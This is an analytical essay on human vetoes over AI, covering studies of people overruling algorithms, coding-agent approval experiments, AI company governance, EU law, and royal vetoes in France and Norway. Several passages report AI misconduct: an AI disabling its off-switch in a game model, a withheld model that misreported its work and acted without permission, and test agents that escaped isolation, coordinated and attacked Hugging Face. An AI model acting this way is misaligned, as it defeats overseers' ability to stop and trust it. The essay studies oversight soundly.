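Two of the game's assumptions fit a value-aggregating AI badly. In the game, the human judges a plan by their own interests and knows those interests better than the machine does. A single veto-holder knows their own wishes but not the town's. If the holder owns land that the reservoir would flood, their veto of the dam is almost no evidence of what the other residents want.

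In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the human is also the AI's only source of information, which they list as an important limitation. A machine that could learn about people's wishes in some other way might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide. A value-aggregating AI can learn from everyone else whose values it aggregates. It could reasonably conclude that it knows the public's wishes better than the veto holder does, and it might be right. If designers want the veto to hold even then, they can't let it depend on the AI's calculation of whether to accept it.

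### Bail judges and hotline workers

The best evidence on how well people do when they overrule algorithms is a few years old and concerns simple risk scores. In one large mid-Atlantic city, bail judges get a report that rates each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested, and recommends release or detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided there between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overruled the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

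A judge may overrule the algorithm just because they are more lenient, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so researchers can estimate this from how defendants behaved under judges who released nearly everyone at the same risk level.

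On average, the judges' decisions to overrule raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random. In the terms used above, those judges had *h* roughly equal to *f* or worse, which is the coin-flipper's veto. (A bail judge has only two options, so refusing one means choosing the other, which gives them more power than a veto-holder would normally have.)

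The other 10% beat the algorithm. They resembled their colleagues in politics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

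So a city would gain by giving only the best tenth of its judges the power to overrule. But the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show reliably who belonged to that tenth, even with an average of about 600 cases each. A veto-holder over an AI might make only a handful of important decisions in a lifetime, too few for anyone to tell from the record whether that person used the veto well.

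Making the veto holder answer to the public may not help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct barely changed, and the judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards. A recommendation can also change decisions by itself. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared cases in which judges did and did not receive one, and found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One explanation that fits the results is that judges find a mistaken decision easier to defend if the algorithm recommended it.

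The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is a more encouraging case. Its staff decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate, and since August 2016 a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a while, a technical fault fed the tool wrong data, which made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment, with records of 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch.

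Staff needed a supervisor's approval to turn away cases that the tool flagged as highest-risk. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. The investigators who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those with a higher true score and for 15% of the others, so the staff's suspicions seem to have been justified.

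De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff could correct the tool because they didn't have to rely on its score alone. They had heard the call, they could look up the family's records, which were still correct, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. This suggests that a veto holder with independent information is more likely to catch an AI's errors than one who sees only the AI's own forecast. The result is modest, though, because most of the scoring errors were small and staff still investigated more than half of the cases that the tool had wrongly flagged.

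Governments have mostly assumed that this kind of checking works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and similar documents. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some stress that officials are free to disagree with it, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green concluded that the vast majority of the evidence is against all three approaches. Many of the policies also call for explanations of an algorithm's output, but explanations did not make people better at using the algorithm and sometimes made them trust wrong outputs more. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

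Green's larger complaint is that a human check can make things worse by reassuring the public about a system that should not be running, and by shifting the blame for failures from the agency that bought the system to a junior official with little power. The check may be better than no check and still be a bad reason to use the algorithm. Green would move the decision from single outputs to the launch by requiring an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to win public approval before using it.

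### Supervising AI agents in 2026

Many AI agents that write and run code ask a person to approve risky steps, and this has prompted new studies. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest, an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of the company's own coding agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

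Anthropic had an interest in the comparison, because it published these figures to explain why it was replacing most of the approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. But these conditions do not easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, which is consistent with Anthropic's observation that ordinary users approve 97% of such requests.

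In the head-to-head results, the humans and the automated check shared a blind spot. The humans caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it caught. A person who reviews only what has passed an automated check would therefore do even worse than the headline figure, because the remaining dangerous commands are the hardest to spot.

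In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people miss errors by having 36 participants each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that passed the automatic tests supplied, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the error in 28 of the 71 attempts at these two tasks that had usable results (39%).

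The failures had little to do with laziness, since participants did some checking beyond what the experiment required in 65 of the 71 tasks. But much of it was generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds, and a person could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the balance came to zero. Participants produced a result that could reveal the task's defect in 35 of the 71 tasks, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

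Participants' confidence was not a reliable sign that they had caught a defect either. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed. Experienced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for beginners. Seeing a test fail also seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed half of the silent defects that came straight after a task with failed tests, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. That last group had only six people, so the result is suggestive at best.

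Wrong AI advice can mislead even medical experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly with good suggestions and 46% with bad ones, while inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%. Training doesn't seem to fully prevent this. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Deliberate errors in ChatGPT's advice still lowered their diagnostic scores.

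Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem grows with time. People who approve a long stream of requests stop reading them, and people who let a machine do a task gradually lose the skill they would need to judge it. If that is right, *h* can change while the same person holds the veto. A good engineer appointed to oversee a town's flood AI may no longer be a good engineer ten years later. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the checkers and making sure they keep practising the underlying work. Both requirements would be easy to write into a veto-holder's terms of office.

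### Disasters that almost never happen

A veto over a powerful AI is mainly for stopping outputs that are rare and catastrophic, but people are worse at noticing things that are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same weakness, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets in these jobs appear far less often than once in a hundred cases.

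This complicates the algebra, because *h* falls along with *p*. With those figures, an AI whose outputs are bad half the time gets a bad one past the holder in 3.5% of cases. If engineers make the AI fifty times safer, that rate drops to 0.3%. This is only about a twelvefold improvement, because the holder is now four times as likely to miss a bad output.

Planting bad examples can help. One team tried seven remedies, and the only one that worked was adding short bursts in which targets were common and searchers got feedback, but it also produced more false alarms. That trade is probably worth making for catastrophic outputs, though it depends on the ratio of *L* to *B*. A town could mix known bad plans with the real ones, which would keep the holder alert and also provide an estimate of *h*.

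That estimate would apply only to the kind of bad plan that somebody knew how to write. The published studies have the same limit. If one output in 10,000 is catastrophic, researchers would have to watch about 30,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. They plant errors instead, and they can plant only the kinds they already recognise. Researchers can check code against tests and bail decisions against court records, but no record exists that could show whether six townspeople would have come to prefer the levee. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, complain that most experiments on human oversight use artificial tasks and indirect measures even for ordinary software.

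Somebody clicking through their fiftieth permission request may also have little in common with a Last Judge, who might spend a year on a single decision. People seem to look harder at bigger questions. Anthropic's users reject 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the agent's overall plans, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with as a matter of taste. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said they would have checked more if the task had mattered. The studies are therefore a better guide to a veto holder who reviews outputs every day than to one who decides once.

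A judge who decides only once also never learns how well they did. Participants in the programming study fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the Last Judge gets neither practice nor results. Any disaster that reaches such a judge will also have looked fine to everyone who checked earlier.

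Nobody has measured *h*, the share of disasters a veto holder catches, for outputs that are both catastrophic and persuasive, so a designer has to guess, and a low guess is safer. If one output in a hundred is disastrous, a holder who catches 5% of disasters and blocks 3% of good outputs prevents more harm than they cause once a disaster is about 60 times as bad as a good output is good. If a disaster is a thousand times as bad, the holder prevents far more harm than they cause, but the town still shouldn't run the AI, because 19 disasters in 20 would get past them.

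## Who can stop a leading AI system today?

As of December 2026, the people with the most direct power to stop a leading AI system either work for the company that built it or sit on a body the company set up. These powers apply to chatbots and agents such as ChatGPT and Claude, since nobody yet runs a value-aggregating AI as ambitious as the one Yudkowsky proposed. But the same companies would probably build such an AI and start from the controls they already have.

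### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public mission) that builds and sells the models. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions before they let OpenAI adopt this structure in October 2025. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. In safety and security decisions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

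The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to stop a model. It can demand safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model passes the company's risk thresholds. The published terms don't mention anyone who can overturn such a halt, so the committee's veto appears absolute under those terms. However, its members sit on the Foundation's board, which could presumably replace them.

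The chair of the four-member committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, described its power more mildly to Fortune (2025), as an ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say then whether the committee had ever used it. The next year he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the restructuring, quotes his testimony that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that it had held up other releases by asking questions, and that nobody had pushed back. The committee's veto is therefore more than a formality, although the public doesn't know which models it delayed, or why.

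Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee is independent enough. Kolter is the only Foundation director who doesn't also sit on the corporation's board, so the other three members review releases by a company they help direct. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not named the second separate director that the agreements required within a year. The members work part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have their own staff. A part-time committee without staff has to rely on what the company tells it, whereas the hotline workers in Allegheny County could look up a family's records themselves.

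OpenAI also hasn't published its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell which decisions the committee may block.

Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Delaware's voters therefore elect the person who represents humanity in this role. The attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance, but the published terms don't include a power to block a model.

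### The model that OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports the reasons that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave the Wall Street Journal. The model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even if that might be unsafe.

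Nobody can veto a step that the AI takes without asking, and a false report afterwards makes the step harder to discover and reverse.

It is less clear who made the decision. Jain explains it on the company's behalf in both Zeff's account and Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the rules it published in April 2025 for handling severe risks, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendations, and Kolter's committee oversees the result. If OpenAI followed this process for GPT-6.1 Astra, its executives made the decision, and the committee only had to agree.

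That would mean the company stopped itself. It gave up a launch days or weeks away, which is good evidence that its tests can change a commercial decision. But the same executives could have chosen to release the model, and it would then have been up to the committee to stop them.

The decision was also fairly low-stakes compared with the ones a veto-holder might face over a value-aggregating AI. Customers could keep using older models, so a false alarm would have delayed their progress by only a few months. The evidence came from tests that compared the model with its predecessor, and no such comparison exists for a plan to reorganise a society. OpenAI turned to improving the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. Those models may also be better at hiding the same faults from the people who check them.

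### Harm before the release

A veto over releases comes too late if a model does harm while the company is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code.

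OpenAI's staff had a chance to stop this. On 27 June, they linked suspicious activity to the test, but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed testing three days later. It realised its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face made the attack public, about a week after it happened. This was a miss, in the sense used earlier, by people who had the authority they needed. Nobody outside the company knows whether anyone told Kolter's committee about the warning signs.

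OpenAI has since made stopping faster. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the company now trains models without an internet connection and automatically halts the work if monitors detect that a model has got online. A research model's output also stops within 35 seconds of someone giving the order. In November, OpenAI's *Safety* news page announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. These measures should limit the damage from the next escape, and the automatic halt doesn't depend on anyone's judgment at the time. The 35-second stop, however, still requires someone to give the order, which nobody did in time in the summer.

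California can penalise OpenAI for breaking its own *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document that sets out how the company means to comply with new rules in California and the EU. According to Not For Private Gain, though, this framework mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders, while the older *Preparedness Framework* also covers models that only its staff use. OpenAI says it will keep following both. The company is therefore largely responsible for enforcing its own stricter promises about internal models.

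### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which makes Claude, listed its shares in November 2026, but the new shareholders have little control over it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, names four trustees as of October: Neil Shah, who works in global health; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; security expert Richard Fontaine; and physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty, and the trustees choose new members. Anthropic's seven founders hold special stock that lets a majority of them control 50.1% of the shareholders' votes, enough to elect the other three directors.

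The trustees' best-documented power is therefore indirect. To stop a model against the managers' wishes, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they elected, and the directors would then have to instruct the managers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can also stop company decisions, but calls the trust opaque. Shortly before the listing, loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust was not public. Outsiders cannot tell how far the trust's powers extend without seeing its terms.

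The trustees also face a check on one designated seat among their four. A board committee can refuse to approve the trust's nominee for that seat, and Anthropic's employees then vote to settle the dispute. The same applies if the trustees try to remove that director without alleging misconduct. AI companies rarely name a body to settle disputes over a veto, although this veto concerns a director's job and not an AI's output.

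A vacant board seat can matter more than any of this. In October, one of the trust's four seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. Under the pre-listing rules that loops describes, the chief executive breaks ties. The trust could therefore lose its majority and Dario Amodei, the chief executive and the person it is most likely to want to restrain, could gain the deciding vote. The trustees could prevent this by filling the seat.

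### What Anthropic asks Claude to accept

The Off-Switch Game suggests that an AI which decides for itself when to respect a veto will stop respecting it once it is confident enough. Anthropic tries to avoid this in Claude's constitution, a document published in January 2026 that describes the character and values it wants its models to have. Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own judgment. Claude may disagree and may refuse, as a "conscientious objector", to take part in something it finds wrong, but it must not lie, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist being shut down or retrained.

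Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, from the businesses that build products with it and from the people who use those products. If they disagree about safety, the constitution gives the final say to Anthropic's official decision-making processes. Anthropic's justification is that current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, not that it is especially wise. It also reasons that an AI that chose its own overseer would already be out of control.

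An individual employee who bypasses those processes has no such authority, and neither does a thief who steals the model. In either case, or if Anthropic itself engages in extreme misconduct, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive. It still shouldn't resist a shutdown, and it may not replace an illegitimate controller with one it considers better.

This is a sensible rule for an AI whose values nobody can verify, because a mistaken AI would be as confident as a correct one that it had found a better overseer. The rule fits less well for an AI that aggregates human values, which might have learned that nearly everyone wants a different body to be in charge. Under this rule, it could tell people so but not act on it. The constitution also describes what Anthropic trains for, and training may not fully succeed.

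### Stop buttons in European law

The EU's AI Act requires a human check, though for a different purpose. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a water supply. Makers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their outputs, and interrupt them with a stop button or similar control. Makers must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

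Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, has a stricter rule. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Either person can therefore block any action based on the match, though both may well make the same mistake if they are looking at the same blurred photograph.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. For now, Europeans have no general legal right to a working stop button.

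The Act deals separately with general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and can fine a company that doesn't comply. Its enforcement powers began in August 2026. This is the clearest legal power any public authority in the West has to take a leading model off the market, but it applies only within the EU.

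The article's stop button and the Commission's power also belong to different people. An official who uses a high-risk system can reject one of its outputs but can't withdraw the model. The Commission can act against the model, but it doesn't review individual outputs.

### When the companies asked the public

The two companies have also run small experiments in value aggregation. In October 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, published *Collective Constitutional AI*. About 1,000 Americans voted online on rules for an AI and could add their own. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

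The votes revealed two groups with different opinions, and the researchers built a "public constitution" from statements that both groups supported. This rule excluded a statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The rule therefore gave each group a kind of veto over statements the other wanted, before Anthropic decided anything.

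About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution at the time. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one small model on each constitution. The model trained on the public one showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well at language and mathematics, so Anthropic had little basis for rejecting it as less capable. But the exercise was research, and Anthropic kept its own constitution for its products. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it added one principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights.

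OpenAI's collective alignment project, published in August 2025, dealt more directly with the rules of a working product. More than 1,000 people from many countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. Researchers compared these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, and turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some of the changes and put off others.

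OpenAI turned down two things that participants had wanted. It declined to let its models write political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of large-scale individualised political targeting. It agreed in principle to allow erotica for consenting adults, but said it needed more research and preparation first.

### Is a company's refusal an absolute veto?

No participant in either project, and no outside body, could overturn the company's refusal. In that respect the refusals were absolute vetoes. OpenAI described its refusal on erotica as only a delay, but it alone could decide when the delay would end, so the difference was small for the participants.

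In another respect, the companies had much more than a veto. They chose the participants, the questions and the counting method, and then wrote the final rules. They could rewrite the participants' proposals, as some Latin American presidents can rewrite bills, and if they did nothing, their existing rules stayed in force.

The companies asked for advice, and neither offered to be bound by the result, as it might have been by a citizens' assembly with real powers. Rejecting that advice may therefore not count as a veto, but the companies still made the decision. Likewise, if a developer could set aside a value-aggregating AI's output as advice, the developer would be the one choosing.

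The refusals may still have been right. Most of the people whom a tailored political message would manipulate were not among OpenAI's thousand participants, and a majority of participants can't consent for them. OpenAI also published what it had declined and why, which made its decisions easier to challenge than if it had silently left out the unwelcome results. Users who disagree can switch to another company's model, which limits the effect of one developer's refusal, but that limit would disappear if one AI acted for everybody.

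### Which humans?

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI at all. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees had come to think that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also collected past remarks by Amodei, who said in February that people would want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical" decisions to AI, but that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. In a 2024 essay, he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps according to rules derived from human values, which would give a value-aggregating AI a great deal of power.

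Those who favour a handover to AI point to self-driving cars. Once the cars have fewer accidents than people do, they argue, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths. The same reasoning counts against a human veto over any AI that goes wrong less often than the person checking it. The argument is strong for driving, where anyone can count accidents, but much weaker for deciding what a society should want, because there is no agreed record of which past decisions were mistakes.

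Amodei's rivals objected to the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), he also said that giving up "all agency and control" in exchange for curing cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch".

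Amodei replied the day the article appeared. In Castro (2026), *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control" without building anything different. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

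His distinction is useful, but a value-aggregating AI can fall on either side of it. An AI that works out which flood policy best fits a river town's wishes is doing a task, but if the town automatically builds whatever it proposes, the AI is governing. The difference depends on whether somebody can still refuse and seriously considers doing so. An official who approves nearly everything, as users of Anthropic's coding agent do, may leave the AI governing in practice. Amodei said it probably wouldn't be safe for Claude to build its own successors without supervision, but he didn't say how much supervision would be enough.

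The other side's call for human control has a larger gap, because it doesn't specify which humans should have control. Suppose the town's AI proposes a levee. The mayor might block it, the developer's safety committee might shut the system down from another continent, or 51 residents might outvote the other 49. All three are forms of human control, and they could lead to different outcomes for the town. Wang and Altman were arguing against handing control to machines, and their remarks don't help to choose among these options. Amodei's phrase "legitimate democratic processes" comes closer to identifying who should decide. For now, though, Claude's constitution gives the final say to Anthropic's own processes, which must obey the law but are not run by elected officials.

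## Should a veto block for good or only delay?

When OpenAI put off its participants' request to allow erotica, it kept the power to decide when the delay would end. The holder of a suspensive veto lacks that power, because the veto lapses even if the holder still objects. Overturning a suspensive veto usually requires waiting rather than a larger majority, whereas the US Congress can override the president's veto immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses.

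### The vote of September 1789

In the summer of 1789, France's National Assembly was writing the country's first constitution and had to decide whether King Louis XVI could refuse a law. At the end of August, between 1,500 and 15,000 men tried to march from Paris to Versailles to stop the deputies from giving him a veto. The deputies disagreed about what the word meant, and one noted that some Parisians took it for a kind of tax.

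Jean-Joseph Mounier, speaking for the committee drafting the constitution, wanted the king's veto to be absolute. He based this on the people's sovereignty rather than the king's. In July, the Assembly had forbidden voters to give their deputies binding instructions, so a majority of deputies might no longer want what their voters wanted. The law therefore only presumed that a vote in the Assembly expressed the people's will. Mounier saw the king as another of the people's representatives, who would refuse a decree he thought the people did not want and could call new elections to find out.

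The comte de Mirabeau, the Assembly's most famous orator, thought that elected deputies tend to turn into an aristocracy hostile to both the king and the people. In his view, the king and the people therefore had a common interest in stopping them. The king was permanent, unlike the deputies, and his officials dealt with the people every day. If the king abused the veto, people could refuse to pay their taxes.

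A Last Judge would have a similar job. But Mounier's and Mirabeau's arguments both depend on the king knowing what the people want better than their deputies do. Daily contact between peasants and tax collectors is a weak reason to think he did.

Opponents feared that the king's ministers would use the veto to stop the revolution. In a speech recorded in the Archives parlementaires, the deputy La Revellière-Lépeaux called it irrational for a nation to sign away its own will. Jacques Necker, the finance minister, warned the king that agitators could say the veto would let the government destroy the nation's hopes in a single day.

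Yet many defenders of the absolute veto expected it to work as a delay. Pierre-Victor Malouet said that if the people persisted in wanting a law, the king would have neither the right nor the ability to resist. Mounier imagined the king asking the Assembly to reconsider and resubmit the law the following year. They still wanted the veto to be formally absolute, because they expected the threat of it to make deputies write more moderate laws, while fear of unpopularity would keep the king from using it often. If king and people still couldn't agree, the nation could always rise in revolt, as the comte d'Antraigues pointed out, but revolt is a destructive way to overturn a veto.

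The two camps were therefore closer than their labels suggest, and disagreed mainly about whether the law should set when the delay ended or leave the king to recognise when he had lost.

Chasset's *Adoption du veto suspensif, lors de la séance du 11 septembre 1789*, an extract from the parliamentary record, reports that the deputies first agreed by a very large majority that the king could refuse laws. They then voted by 673 to 325 that his refusal should only delay them. Necker, who had been seeking such a compromise, told the king that a bare majority is enough to make a law, but not to keep the peace when the question stirs up every interest and passion.

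Ten days later, in *Discussion sur la durée du veto suspensif du Roi*, Mounier, Cazalès and colleagues argued about how long the delay should last, and the Assembly chose the longer of two options by 728 votes to 224. The deputies also avoided a harder problem during that sitting. Joseph-Ignace Guillotin's draft applied the veto to acts of the "constituted" legislature. Another deputy objected that this word implied that the present Assembly could write the constitution without the king's consent, a question the deputies had agreed not to discuss. Guillotin withdrew the word.

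### A delay longer than the crisis

The National Assembly's *The Constitution of 1791*, completed that September, gave the king two months to answer each decree. If he refused, using the words "The King will examine", the same legislature could not present the decree to him again. If the next two legislatures each adopted it in the same terms, it became law without his consent.

A legislature normally sat for two years, so a refusal would hold for a little over two years if the king made it in the legislature's last days, and a little over four if he made it in the first. The first legislature's term was shorter. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Constitution de 1791*, it ended in April 1793, and later legislatures were to meet every second May. A decree the king refused in November 1791 therefore could not become law until May 1795, three and a half years later.

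Deputies could serve two terms in a row but then had to sit out the next. Nobody could therefore vote for the same decree in three successive legislatures, so a decree that passed all three had support from more than one group of deputies.

The king could not veto taxes, and the legislature could not include other matters in a tax decree. The legislature could skip the usual three readings by declaring a matter urgent, but the king could still delay the decree for years. When Thouret presented the draft rules in August 1791 (*Adoption des articles 4 à 8 de la 3e section*), Maximilien Robespierre complained that even two months was too long to leave a law in doubt. He proposed fifteen days, and the other deputies murmured. Thouret also dropped a line that counted the king's silence as a refusal, so the final text obliged the king to answer but didn't settle what would happen if he never did.

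Louis began using his veto within weeks. In November 1791 he blocked a decree that threatened death for émigrés who gathered abroad, and in December he blocked measures against priests who refused an oath of loyalty. In June 1792, with France at war, he vetoed decrees to deport such priests and to set up a camp of 20,000 provincial volunteers near Paris. A crowd broke into the Tuileries palace on 20 June and demanded that he withdraw the vetoes, but he refused.

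On 10 August, Parisian national guards and volunteers from Marseille and Brittany stormed the palace, and the monarchy fell. The legislature suspended the king that day and gave the decrees he had vetoed the force of law. Lumen Learning's *Constitutional Monarchy* dates the monarchy's formal end to six weeks later.

The veto was only one cause. Louis had tried to flee in June 1791, and many people suspected, with some reason, that he was hoping for an enemy victory. But the camp was meant to defend Paris in the summer of 1792, so to its supporters a suspensive veto that delayed it until 1795 was as final as an absolute one. In the river town, a two-week delay would likewise block a plan for a flood that is ten days away.

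### Norway's three Stortings

Norway's constitution of 1814 also gave the king a suspensive veto, and there the delay worked much better. Norway had just entered a union with Sweden, and the two countries shared a king. A bill became law without his consent if three separately elected Stortings (parliaments) passed it unaltered. Under the version in *The Constitution of Norway* (1900), the bill did not qualify if any Storting in between adopted a different resolution.

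Redvaldsen (2015), in *A Mere Ribbon of Silk*, follows a bill to abolish Norway's nobility, about a dozen families of undoubted rank and some doubtful ones. The Storting passed it in 1816 and 1818, and the king refused it both times. Before the third vote, in 1821, King Carl Johan warned that abolition might bring war with the monarchies of Europe. The upper chamber rejected a postponement by only 10 votes to 8, and then both chambers passed the bill. Carl Johan ordered a camp of 6,000 soldiers outside the capital, but he signed on 1 August because the bill would have become law without his signature. The Storting had agreed in principle to compensate the nobles, but they never received anything.

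The delay gave the king five years to bargain and threaten. It also showed that support for the bill had survived two elections and a war scare, which a single vote in 1816 could not have shown. Another drawback was that in 1818 a Storting committee gave up improvements to the bill to keep the wording exactly as before.

The Spectator, a London weekly, reported in 1884 that Norway's kings used their veto very often because it could only delay. That fits the 1789 prediction that a king would hesitate to use an absolute veto. If a veto over an AI can only delay, its designer should therefore expect the holder to use it more, and probably to raise more false alarms.

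### What Norway's rule left out

The three-Storting rule covered ordinary laws. The article on amending the constitution didn't mention the king, and Holmøyvik (2018), in *Constituent Power of 19th Century Norway*, traces sixty years of argument over what that omission meant. The framers had left him out because they thought the people alone, through their representatives, could change the constitution. Royalists later answered that the constitution was a contract between king and people, which neither could change without the other. Frederik Stang argued in 1833, as a young lecturer, that the king could at most delay an amendment, but as head of the government in the 1870s he advised the king to block one for good.

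That amendment would have let government ministers take part in the Storting's debates. The Storting adopted it in 1872, and the king refused to approve it. Œverland (1900), in *History*, explains that the 1872 vote was of little use as one of the three because changes to the government in 1873 made the next version slightly different. The Storting passed the new version in 1874, 1877 and 1880, after three separate elections, so even a suspensive veto would have run out. The king refused each time and claimed an absolute veto. In 1880, the Storting declared the amendment valid without his approval.

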